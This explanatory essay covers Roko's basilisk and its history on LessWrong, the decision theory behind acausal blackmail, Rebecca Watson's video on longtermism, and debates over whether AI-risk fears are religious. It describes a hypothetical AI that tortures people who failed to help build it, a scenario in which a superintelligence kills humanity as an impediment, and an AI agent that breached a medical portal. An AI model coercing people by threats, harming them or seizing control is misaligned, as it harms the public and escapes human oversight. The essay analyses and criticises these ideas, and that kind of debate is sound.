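# Rebecca Watson on Roko's basilisk and the LessWrong rationalists

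## Who is Rebecca Watson, and what is Roko's basilisk?

Rebecca Watson is an American writer and video-maker who became known in the skeptic movement, the organised effort to debunk pseudoscience and paranormal claims. In 2005 she founded Skepchick, a blog about science, skepticism and feminism. She also co-hosted *The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe*, one of the movement's most popular podcasts, until the end of 2014. Since then she has reached much of her audience through YouTube, where she talks about science news, bad research and politics.

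Roko's basilisk comes from a different community that also prides itself on clear thinking. In 2009 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The people who gathered around it and a few related blogs are known as "rationalists", though they have little to do with the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz. Many of them expected AI to one day far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute and now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took donations to work out how to make such an AI safe. Almost anyone could post on LessWrong, so a post there didn't mean that Yudkowsky or anyone else agreed with it.

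### The post of July 2010

On 23 July 2010 a regular contributor who wrote under the name Roko published "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The day before, he had written about how hard it is to give everything to the most important cause in the world without neglecting the people you love. The new post took that worry somewhere much stranger. It was dense with the site's jargon, but the argument goes roughly like this:

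1. Suppose people build a superintelligent AI, and it turns out to be a good one. Yudkowsky's idea of a good one was an AI that pursues "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), meaning what humanity would want on fuller reflection.
2. Such an AI could prevent an enormous amount of suffering and death. Some 150,000 people die every day, so every day of delay is costly, and the AI would have reason to prefer that it had existed sooner.
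3. It can't travel back and hurry anyone along. But some people in 2010 already knew what was at stake and could have given money. If they could predict that the AI would punish them for holding back, they might give more.
4. So the AI might adopt a policy of punishing them.

Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (risks of human extinction or something as bad) and who gave less than all their disposable income. People who had ignored the subject would get a world of "fun and plenty", while the AI would punish those already helping, or "say, the least generous half" of them.

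In the argument, the AI punishes its supporters and spares everyone else because a threat can only influence someone who anticipates it. Torturing someone who had never heard of the AI would achieve nothing, but a person who has read the argument can anticipate the punishment, so the threat could move them. Reading the post was therefore supposed to put you at risk. The name comes from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which a "basilisk" is an image that kills whoever looks at it. LessWrong users first called the post "the Forbidden Post", and one of them coined "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

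An obvious gap in the argument is that the donors might be long dead when the AI arrives. *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed article on RationalWiki, explains that the AI would punish a simulation of the person instead. (RationalWiki is a skeptics' wiki with no connection to LessWrong, despite the name.) This threat is only frightening if you think a sufficiently good copy of you *is* you, a view Yudkowsky had defended on LessWrong. The AI would also have to reconstruct a dead person in detail from data that, as RationalWiki's editors point out, would mostly no longer exist.

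Roko proposed a way out based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky also favoured and which holds that every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. If someone bought a lottery ticket and firmly committed to donating the winnings, some version of them would win and pay the AI off. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, Roko answered "sure".

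Roko argued that *if* you build this kind of AI, it will torture people, and he took that as a reason not to build it. This conclusion is the part of his argument that later retellings most often get backwards. Rob Bensinger, who set out this history in the 2015 LessWrong post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, compares the usual mistake to confusing "if P, then Q" with "P, therefore Q". When one commenter objected that threats of torture would produce a mob with pitchforks outside the Singularity Institute rather than more donations, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob". He wanted Yudkowsky's institute to drop CEV for a design that "can't use negative incentives" on people trying to reduce existential risk. Still, Roko's post also explained how to avoid the torture by buying a lottery ticket, which was bound to confuse outsiders.

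### How could a threat work backwards in time?

Most people who hear the argument object, as commenters on LessWrong did, that torturing the donors of 2010 would use up resources and change nothing. By the time the AI exists, they will have given whatever they were going to give. This is causal decision theory, in which you judge an act by what it causes. It is the most popular decision theory among specialists, and the basilisk fails if the AI follows it.

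Roko was relying on a rival theory of Yudkowsky's, and the case for it is much stronger than the basilisk makes it seem. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each. If both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, you earn more by defecting ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing), so two causal reasoners both defect and get $1 each.

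If the other player is an exact copy of you, it will do whatever you do, so the only possible results are $10 each and $1 each, and cooperating seems plainly right. A causal reasoner defects anyway, because its choice doesn't *cause* the copy's choice. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory takes into account the correlation between the two choices. Two agents who follow it, and who know this about each other, can cooperate without contact, even centuries apart.

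If cooperation can work like that, perhaps blackmail can too. LessWrong's wiki, which also appears on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for AI research, illustrates Roko's idea with two agents. Alice lives first, and she can read the program of Bob, who will exist later. Bob could do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. If Bob is a causal reasoner, Alice can see from the program that he won't waste effort punishing her after the fact, so she keeps her money. If Bob follows timeless decision theory, Alice's accurate model of him is in effect a second copy of his decision, so she will have foreseen whatever he decides. If he is the sort of agent who punishes, she will have paid. The result is an acausal threat, in which Bob has a reason to punish and Alice has a reason to pay, although he has never communicated with her.

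But a person reading LessWrong in 2010 was not in anything like Alice's position. In a long Reddit comment in 2014, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. Without that knowledge, the threat is a bluff, because the AI does best if people believe in the punishment and comply, and it then doesn't bother to torture anyone. A reader who can't inspect the program can't tell a real threat from a bluff, so the reader's vague dread gives the AI no reason to follow through.

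Another option is to refuse. If you never give in to threats, and the blackmailer can predict this, then threatening you is pointless. Yudkowsky made this reply within hours of Roko's post. Later, while discussing a different problem, he gave an example in which two players must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. He thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6. He agrees with a probability of slightly less than 5/6, so the demand is worth just under 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average. This makes demanding more than a fair share unprofitable without requiring him to refuse every time. It is less clear how far this generalises. LessWrong's editors knew of no proof that agents using these newer theories would give in to blackmail, and of no formal proof that they could always avoid it.

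Yudkowsky also pointed out in 2010 that you could just as reasonably imagine an AI with the opposite policy, a familiar objection to Pascal's wager. I think these replies refute the argument Roko actually made.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky's first reaction was far less measured than his later explanations. Near the start of his reply he wrote "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", followed by a warning in capitals. He argued that only thinking in detail about a distant blackmailer could give it a motive to carry out the blackmail, so nobody should think about one that way, let alone encourage others to. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares and giving future superintelligences that motive. He added that he doubted anyone knew enough detail for the danger to be real.

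According to RationalWiki's editors, the post and the whole discussion were gone within four hours. Yudkowsky left a notice in their place saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He wrote that this was reason enough to remove it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". Roko deleted all his contributions and left LessWrong. Moderators removed discussions of the basilisk from the site for the next five years.

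In 2014 Yudkowsky called his outburst foolish. He wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's original scenario was correct, but was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky also feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work. He treated the idea as a potential information hazard, meaning information that could harm people if it spreads, and saw no benefit in anyone reading it.

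Not everyone on LessWrong accepted this account. Under Bensinger's post, one critic quoted the 2010 reply at length as evidence that Yudkowsky had found the argument plausible enough to frighten him. Another wrote that many members rejected Roko's version but thought something similar was plausible, so people who mock the site for believing in the basilisk are mistaken, but not completely. The 2010 reply supports a middle reading. Yudkowsky hoped and mostly believed that the argument was wrong, but worried enough about repaired versions to want the subject closed.

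### Who was actually frightened?

The best first-hand evidence of distress comes from Roko. A few months after leaving, he wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas", and he put the probability of the harm he feared at about 1 in 500.

Much of the rest is second-hand. One person at the Singularity Institute, whom Roko didn't name, had the famous nightmares. Yudkowsky's notice about psychological damage included no names or numbers. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because distressed LessWrong readers were emailing them for help. That is a first-hand report, but the article doesn't reproduce or count the emails. The anthropologist Beth Singler writes in the abstract of *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) that the thought experiment "caused uproar and anxiety" on the forum. This fits the other accounts but doesn't show how many people were anxious.

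A 2016 survey asked current and former LessWrong readers whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk. Of those who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, another 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worry about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no. On a separate question, 93 of 1,518 people said their longest spell of worry had lasted a day or more. Asked whether Roko's argument was correct, 1,055 of 1,469 people said no, 75 said yes, and 339 said yes but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons. The respondents were self-selected and answered six years after the event, so these figures can't show what the forum was like in July 2010. But they make it hard to argue either that nobody was ever bothered or that the community as a whole believed in the basilisk.

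### How the ban made the basilisk famous

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor had inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that the site's users accepted the argument, and wrote, "Yes they really do believe that." People on LessWrong couldn't easily correct this, because the ban covered corrections too, and RationalWiki remained the main source on the subject for years. The moderators also deleted many counterarguments, which left anyone who was frightened with less to reassure them.

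In July 2014 *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Later that year the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and LessWrong users discussed the visitors they expected in a thread called *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. One commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's reaction had caused "probably a hundred more people" to hear of the idea. Another argued that he could hardly complain about people learning of it from RationalWiki after he had censored it on LessWrong for years. A third suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money for his institute.

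LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own page about the basilisk. By then the press had turned Roko's warning against building such an AI into advice to help build one. *Business Insider* had told its readers that the robots would kill them if they didn't help. Bensinger complained that writers kept saying people used the basilisk as an argument to raise money, without citing anyone who had. The reversed version persisted, and in a 2018 episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer gives the basilisk as his reason for working on an AI. That same spring, Elon Musk and the musician Grimes got together over a pun on its name.

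## What did Watson say about the basilisk, Musk and Grimes?

Watson has made many videos and may have joked about the basilisk in one of them, but it is hard to find any piece in which she discusses it or Musk's relationship with Grimes. The closest is a December 2022 video about the philosophy of the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. In it she discusses ideas that many rationalists share, and she mentions Musk mainly because of how many children he has.

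### How the pun became news

In 2015 the Canadian musician Grimes (Claire Boucher) released a video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". One of its characters is called Rococo Basilisk, after Roko's basilisk and rococo, the ornate style of eighteenth-century France. Jalopnik's *Your Guide To Grimes And Elon Musk* quotes her telling the music channel Fuse that the character is "doomed to be eternally tortured by an artificial intelligence" but also "kind of like Marie Antoinette". So Grimes used the name for the AI's victim rather than for the dangerous idea.

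About three years later, Musk thought of the same pun. According to Page Six, the *New York Post*'s gossip column, he was looking into it when he found that Grimes had already made it, and he contacted her. An unnamed insider said Grimes told him that nobody else had understood the joke in three years. "They were both poking fun at AI," the insider added.

Stereogum's *The Week Grimes And Elon Musk Broke The Internet* (2018) notes that Musk was already replying to Grimes's tweets in April 2018. On Monday 7 May he tweeted "Rococo basilisk", followed by a link to Wikipedia's article on rococo. Vice called the tweet an "unremarkable dad joke". The same day, he and Grimes appeared as a couple at the Met Gala, the annual fashion benefit in New York, and Page Six's account of how they met soon spread widely.

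Musk and Grimes were already together when he tweeted the joke, though headlines like *This Horrifying AI Thought Experiment Got Elon Musk a Date* (2018) can give the impression that he tweeted it and she answered. If Page Six is right, a joke he hadn't yet made in public brought them together. The music video, the tweet and the gala are all on record, but the story of how the two got in touch depends on Page Six and its insider.

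None of this suggests that either of them believed Roko's argument. But reporters now had to explain it to people who had never heard of LessWrong, and they simplified it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, by Sophie Ward, presents Roko as asking what we should do if we are "certain" that an all-powerful AI is coming, though Roko wasn't certain of that. Ward also likens the idea to a bet on a vengeful God, but there is no sign of that comparison in Watson's video.

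### Watson's video on longtermism

Watson published *How Reasonable Philosophies Led to FTX’s Crypto Scam Collapsing* (2022) on Skepchick, with a transcript, a month after the collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. One of her patrons had asked which beliefs she had held a year earlier but was no longer so sure about. She named three:

- effective altruism, which she describes as working out how to do the most good with what we have;
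- utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise happiness;
- longtermism, the view that we should prioritise humanity's future.

Effective altruism grew up alongside LessWrong and the two communities share many members, but Watson doesn't mention LessWrong or Yudkowsky.

She had some sympathy for all three. She had talked about research suggesting that the best way to help poor people is to give them money, and she generally thought an action was moral if it increased wellbeing. She had also looked forward to people settling other planets and uploading their minds to the cloud, "because, well, I guess because I don't want to die".

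In Watson's argument, someone who takes all three ideas very seriously at once reads effective altruism as a demand to spend everything on the single best cause. Under utilitarianism, that cause is whichever one adds the most happiness. Longtermism counts future people, who would be so numerous that their happiness outweighs everything else. The best use of money is therefore whatever makes that future happen, and Watson lists space travel, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and body augmentation.

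AI comes up only in that list, as something longtermists want to build. Many of them, and most of the rationalists around Yudkowsky, were at least as worried that AI would wipe out humanity. Watson doesn't discuss that fear, so we can't tell from the video whether she found it silly.

Watson contrasts longtermism with the philosopher Peter Singer's 1971 claim that it "makes no moral difference" whether the person you can help is a neighbour's child or a stranger in Bengal. She argues that, on the longtermist view, a billionaire trying to put people on Mars is worth more than a poor, elderly woman in a Mumbai slum. But a longtermist can hold that both lives matter equally in themselves and still think the billionaire's survival would do more for other people. That distinction wouldn't help the woman in Mumbai if the money went to the billionaire.

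### FTX and the 10^45 people

Watson says Bankman-Fried's beliefs "resulted in him scamming billions of dollars from people". She was right about the scam, since a New York jury convicted him in November 2023 of fraud and conspiracy over the use of customers' deposits. She also calls FTX a "pyramid scheme", which is wrong because the core of the fraud was taking those deposits, not paying early investors with later investors' money.

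It's harder to show that Bankman-Fried's philosophy was the cause, but later testimony at his trial gives Watson's case some support. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that. But William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who had introduced him to effective altruism, condemned the apparent fraud as soon as FTX collapsed and said the movement had long warned against reasoning that the ends justify the means. Watson calls MacAskill Bankman-Fried's "mentor" but doesn't mention this response.

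She then says that longtermism "could literally justify genocide", and asks what the population of Africa is worth against 10^45 future people. About 1.4 billion people live in Africa. If the total number of happy lives is all that counts, killing them all would be worth it if it raised the chance of that future by more than about 1.4 in 10^36. Watson leaves out probability and treats the 10^45 people as certain to exist, but including it barely weakens her objection. A utilitarian's best reply is that a genocide would be far more likely to wreck the future than to secure it. That is probably true, but it makes whether genocide is wrong depend on a forecast.

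Skepchick's transcript correctly attributes the figure of 10^45 to a paper by MacAskill and another Oxford philosopher, Hilary Greaves. It is their estimate for digital minds spread across the Milky Way, the most crowded future they consider. Watson makes two minor errors. She dates the paper to "last June", although it came out in June 2021, and she writes out the number with the wrong count of zeros. More seriously, she omits that Greaves and MacAskill limit their claim about what people *ought* to do to cases where no serious moral constraint, such as the rule against killing, stands in the way. Strict utilitarians don't accept such constraints, so her argument works against longtermists who are strict utilitarians, but not against longtermists in general.

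### Musk's children

Watson brings up Musk when she asks whether longtermists have "dabbled in eugenics" and answers with "a resounding 'yes'". She says men like him have realised they probably won't live to see the technology that would let them live forever, so they have lots of children instead, partly because they think their success is in their genes.

Watson doesn't quote Musk saying any of this. His public reason is that falling birth rates threaten civilisation, and Watson does mention his constant tweets about population collapse. Musk had some connection to longtermism, as he had recommended MacAskill's book on it that August as close to his own philosophy. But having a large family isn't eugenics, and the thwarted wish for immortality is Watson's guess.

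Watson says Musk has ten children "that we know of", which was correct at the time if you include a son who died in infancy. Two of the ten were his children with Grimes, whom Watson doesn't name. Her caution was justified, because the couple had a third child that year who only became publicly known in 2023.

Her other examples are weaker still as evidence about longtermists. One is the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, who planned to impregnate 20 women and to have his head and penis frozen. Watson gives no reason to think he was a longtermist. The other is a pair of "pronatalists", who campaign for higher birth rates. They were selecting embryos for intelligence, which at least is what most people would understand by eugenics. When a reporter asked them about eugenics, they laughed and said they would put "hipster eugenicist" on their business cards.

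### What Watson changed her mind about

Watson jokes through much of the video, but she says near the start that she isn't exaggerating when she calls these ideas potentially dangerous to all of humanity. Even so, her own views changed little. She still wants people to check whether charities work, thinks we should increase happiness "to a moderate degree", and would love to see humanity spread across the stars. She mostly reconsidered her hope of living forever, which she now suspects is selfish and might benefit only the very rich. She would rather care about the people alive now and the next few generations, an outlook she calls "midtermism".

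Rationalists don't appear to have replied to the video, and Watson doesn't appear to have revised what she said in it. She mentions religion only in her closing line, where she recommends "Moderation in all things, and especially in philosophy and religion". She doesn't call longtermism a religion or mention Pascal.

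## Are the basilisk and rationalist fears of AI a Pascal's wager or a religion?

Watson doesn't mention Pascal, but many others who write about the basilisk do. Their comparison to Pascal's wager holds up fairly well, but it applies only to one short argument from 2010. Some critics go much further and say that the rationalists' whole fear of AI is a religion, or close to one. That claim doesn't follow from the comparison and needs its own evidence.

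### The wager in numbers

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that you should bet on God even if you doubt that he exists. If you believe and you're wrong, you lose a little, but if you're right, you gain an infinite reward. Any chance of that reward, however small, is worth more than the little you stand to lose. *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, an essay on the science blog Last Word on Nothing, likens the basilisk to "the deal offered by most religions", in which a benevolent superintelligence tortures you for ever if you don't support its agenda.

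Roko's punishment doesn't have to be infinite for the same reasoning to work. Suppose that helping to build the AI would make you worse off by one unit. You think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a future AI will punish you if you don't help, and the punishment would make you worse off by a trillion units.

- If you help, you lose 1.
- If you don't, you lose 1,000,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1,000 on average.

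Helping looks like a bargain, even though you're 99.9999999% sure that nothing would have happened to you.

When the stakes are finite, this is more exactly called Pascal's mugging, a term Yudkowsky coined in 2007. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return double the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until he promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life, and Pascal hands over the wallet. If promises can grow faster than your doubts, anyone who names a big enough number can take everything you own. Yudkowsky meant this as a problem for expected-value reasoning, so rationalists had a name for the problem three years before Roko's post.

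Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered one way out of this kind of wager. He argued that the more extraordinary a promised payoff is, the less likely you should think it is. If your probability estimate falls faster than the threat grows, bigger threats count for less.

The more familiar reply is to imagine an opposite AI, which punishes people who *did* help. Suppose it is as likely as the first AI and its punishment is as severe. Helping now saves you an expected loss of 1,000 but exposes you to an equal one. The two threats cancel, so you are worse off by the 1 you gave up to help.

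But the cancellation fails if the probabilities differ even slightly. Call the probability of the first AI *p*, the probability of its opposite *q*, and the size of the punishment *D*. Helping is the better choice whenever (*p* − *q*) × *D* is more than 1. In this example, *p* only has to exceed *q* by just over one in a trillion, or a tenth of a percent of *p*. Nobody can estimate the odds of imaginary AIs that finely. A believer could add that the first AI is more likely because it has an obvious motive, which is to exist sooner. But a rival AI might want to punish people who worked for its competitor.

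The decision therefore depends entirely on a tiny difference between two guesses, with no evidence for either. That seems a better reason to ignore the calculation than a claim that the threats cancel exactly. If the punishments are infinite, the calculation can't even produce an answer, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

### A punisher that needs a reason

On the traditional picture, Pascal's God sends sinners to hell whether or not the threat ever deterred anyone. But Roko's AI is benevolent, and it punishes people only because their fear of punishment would get it built sooner.

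The probability of punishment depends partly on you, because the AI gains nothing by threatening someone who never gives in. This differs from Pascal's wager, where your refusal doesn't make God less likely to exist. Suppose refusing cuts the chance of punishment from one in a billion to one in ten trillion. Your expected loss is then 0.1 if you refuse and still 1 if you help.

A believer could argue that some AI might punish refusers anyway, out of spite or because of a bug, but then Roko's reason for expecting this AI rather than its opposite would no longer apply. Without that reason, we are again comparing two guesses.

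*Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a post on the Freethought Blogs network, adds that Pascal's wager is meant for everyone, while the basilisk applies only to people who accept about five very specific ideas, "one of which Yudkowsky personally invented". So the basilisk has the structure of a wager, but it needs extra premises, and a reader can dismiss it by rejecting any one of them.

### Bensinger's complaint about the label

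Rob Bensinger objected to the comparison for a different reason. When he wrote *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, RationalWiki introduced the basilisk as "a futurist version of Pascal's wager" and said people used it to promote certain ideas about superintelligence, or even to get donations. Nobody had cited an example, and Bensinger suspected that writers had given in to "the temptation to round off weird ideas to the nearest religious trope". He considered the mistake serious because using a bad argument to extort money is much worse than owning a blog where someone once posted one.

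He is right about Roko's purpose. Pascal wanted people to believe in God, whereas Roko wanted Yudkowsky's institute to change its plans. A closer religious parallel would be a churchgoer who works out that his church's God would torture the faithful, and asks for a different creed. One commenter under *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* adds that if the idea had been a ploy for donations, Yudkowsky would have promoted it instead of banning it.

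But even if the label misdescribes what Roko wanted, it can still fit the choice he described. Anyone who accepted his premises, and expected somebody to build the AI anyway, would have to make a modest sacrifice now or risk something terrible later. Roko even suggested a cheap way to do this, with his lottery ticket. RationalWiki's editors later changed their *Roko's basilisk* article to say that the idea "resembles" a futurist version of the wager. That wording is fairer, although they still wrote that it suggests people should accept or fund those ideas.

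### Singler's study of implicit religion

The most careful case for the religious comparison is Beth Singler's *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, published in the journal *Implicit Religion*. Scholars use that term for commitments that work like religion in settings that call themselves secular. Singler argues that the LessWrong community showed implicit religion in expecting the future AI to be a being with its own aims. She is interested in the tension between this expectation and the community's open atheism. Its members wanted to perfect human reason and looked down on religion and "Goddists", yet they retold a story with a judge and a punishment.

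Her references include Roko's post, Yudkowsky's comments from 2010 and 2014, wiki pages, press coverage and Reddit threads. Two of the threads come from a forum devoted to the basilisk and are titled as refutations of it. Singler approached this material as an anthropologist. She announced the research in *Don’t Read This Post* (2016), writing that the paper "will not debate the logic, or validity" of the argument. She wanted to see how such communities draw the line between the religious and the secular.

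This approach is good at showing where a story came from and how people talk about it, but it can't show how many of them believed it. The basilisk would be an unusual creed, since commenters rejected Roko's argument when he posted it and only about 5% of those who answered the question in the 2016 survey accepted it outright. Singler's argument applies better to the wider expectation that a superintelligence is coming, which many more rationalists share.

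### Rationalist groups that went wrong

The rationalist Ozy Brennan also offers evidence from inside the community in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in August 2025. Brennan interviewed ten people with ties to such groups, including exes and former clients. By Brennan's count, the community has hosted "perhaps half a dozen" small groups with very strange beliefs. The best known are the Zizians, whom Brennan describes as linked to six violent deaths. At another group, Leverage Research, staff began to use "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes, and many came to take the occult seriously. The organisation broke into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

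Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that beliefs were the core of the problem in their groups, whereas academics who study cults often treat beliefs as secondary to isolation, lack of sleep or a controlling leader. Brennan blames the Zizians' violence on an obscure version of decision theory, in which you should always escalate when threatened. This sounds loosely related to the advice never to give in to blackmail, but much more harmful. Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians' inner workings is speculative, because the group has no former members to ask.

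Fear of AI contributed too. If you think humanity is about to go extinct, it is hard to see the point of being a nurse or a novelist, and anything you do to help can easily feel heroic. Mike Blume, who lived in an early rationalist group house, remembers getting himself up in the morning by thinking that the whole future of the universe depended on it. This worked out well for him. He learned to program, became less depressed and now donates to charity.

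Religions can do both of these things to people, so the comparison has some merit. But Blume believed in the cause as sincerely as people in the groups that fell apart. Brennan found that groups did better when they had an outside task, such as writing papers or learning to code, and worse when they spent ten hours at a time analysing each other's motives. Brennan considers the wider community "remarkably functional" and reports one interviewee's guess that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only more interesting to read about. Ten interviews are too few to settle that, and Brennan doesn't compare rates of dysfunction with those in other subcultures.

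### The ordinary case for AI risk

Most rationalists who fear AI worry about misalignment, not punishment. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and these rationalists think a very capable one might get rid of people in its way. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes an example from "AI 2027", a scenario that the blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because humans have become "too much of an impediment".

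That paradise followed by an apocalypse understandably reminds people of religion, but the AI doesn't judge anyone. It kills the people who worried about it along with everyone else. Pascal's wager only works if belief is rewarded, and believing in this AI brings no reward.

The probabilities also differ. Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three, at least 200 million times the one in a billion used above. At those odds, the stakes don't have to be astronomical. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive today, before counting anyone in the future. A single donor's chance of making the difference may still be tiny, but so is the chance that one vote decides an election. Pascal's problem does arise when longtermists multiply a tiny probability by Watson's 10^45 future people.

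The larger weakness is that "one in five" is Alexander's judgement rather than a measurement. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) starts from the models' record. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. He recalls a 2022 debate about GPT-3, which couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such mistakes, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum.

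Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be increased indefinitely. He argues that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. So far, Alexander has been closer to right about how much the models would improve. But a more capable model isn't necessarily hostile, and the trophies aren't evidence of what GPT-9 would try to do.

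That requires looking at how models behave, which companies and outside evaluators were trying to do in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In August Anthropic published its own risk report, which is 186 pages long according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post explaining it. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still support "very low".

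Anthropic's rating of "low" is evidence against the view that the danger is already high, although Anthropic was judging its own models and the rating covers only the period up to mid-July. A weak model can be safe because it can't do much damage, but that will be less reassuring as models improve.

In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal. Zack Korman argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) that the breach shows the real danger is mundane, and that the labs are making it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". The breach is good evidence that agents can do harm their developers didn't intend, but much weaker evidence that they will wipe us out. Still, people can argue about evidence like this and change their minds, which they can't do with Roko's one-in-a-billion chance.

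### Is any of this pseudoscience?

Skeptics usually reserve the word "pseudoscience" for things like astrology and homeopathy, whose promoters claim the authority of science but ignore its tests. Roko didn't claim experimental support. He reasoned from mostly philosophical premises and drew on a respectable subject.

In Newcomb's problem, a machine that can predict your choices offers you two boxes, and you can take one or both. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the machine predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. People who take only that box come out far richer, but the contents are already fixed when they choose, so taking both would get them $1,000 more. As Bensinger points out, academics disagree about such cases.

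*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* makes the fairer complaint that Yudkowsky wrote 120 pages about timeless decision theory without constructing it, so nobody can work out what it recommends in a given case. The theory is therefore unfinished, and the basilisk is a bad philosophical argument built on it. The word "pseudoscience" would fit the idea of rebuilding a dead person's mind from scraps of data if someone presented that idea as established fact.

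Predictions that AI will kill everyone are claims about the world, so the charge at least makes sense here. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer. Neil Chilson (2026) reviews a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* and objects that they make an extraordinary claim without the extraordinary evidence it requires.

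Nobody can test the theory by waiting for human extinction, but people can check the steps that are supposed to lead there. "AI 2027" is named after the year its authors thought single most likely, although their median estimates were somewhat later. If forecasters keep moving the dates back as they pass, without becoming less confident, "pseudoscience" will start to fit.

### "Doom cults" and the truth

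In autumn 2026 the comparison with religion became a political fight. Ian Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) traces the public alarm to 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Several AI leaders then called for slower development. President Trump replied that the idea of an AI takeover was "a hoax", and the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Herb Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Critics unconnected to the administration were just as harsh. Émile Torres's *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) called the movement "a dangerous cult", and Craig Johnson's *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy* (2026) described rationalists as awaiting a "Machine God". Peter Singer defended the movement in *The critics of the effective altruism movement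 don’t understand it* (2026), pointing to $1.4 billion for charities that should save over 340,000 lives. Abi Olvera's *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) said that many members, even in AI safety, don't expect AI to kill everyone. Nolan and Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which suggests that the fear extends well beyond the movement.

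A belief can look religious and still be true. Pinker takes his title from a song about nuclear war that Tom Lehrer was singing in 1959. The missiles were real, even though the fear that fire from the sky would kill everyone resembled a biblical prophecy.

The resemblance matters more when you are deciding how far to trust the believers. People have always been drawn to stories about the end of the world, so a close-knit group's sincere belief in one is weak evidence for it. That is a reason to discount a rationalist's gut feeling that doom is likely, but not to discount a record of what an AI agent did. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* treats the popular versions of these philosophies as absurd and expresses concern that so many people who predict doom believe in them, but it doesn't conclude from this that AI is safe.
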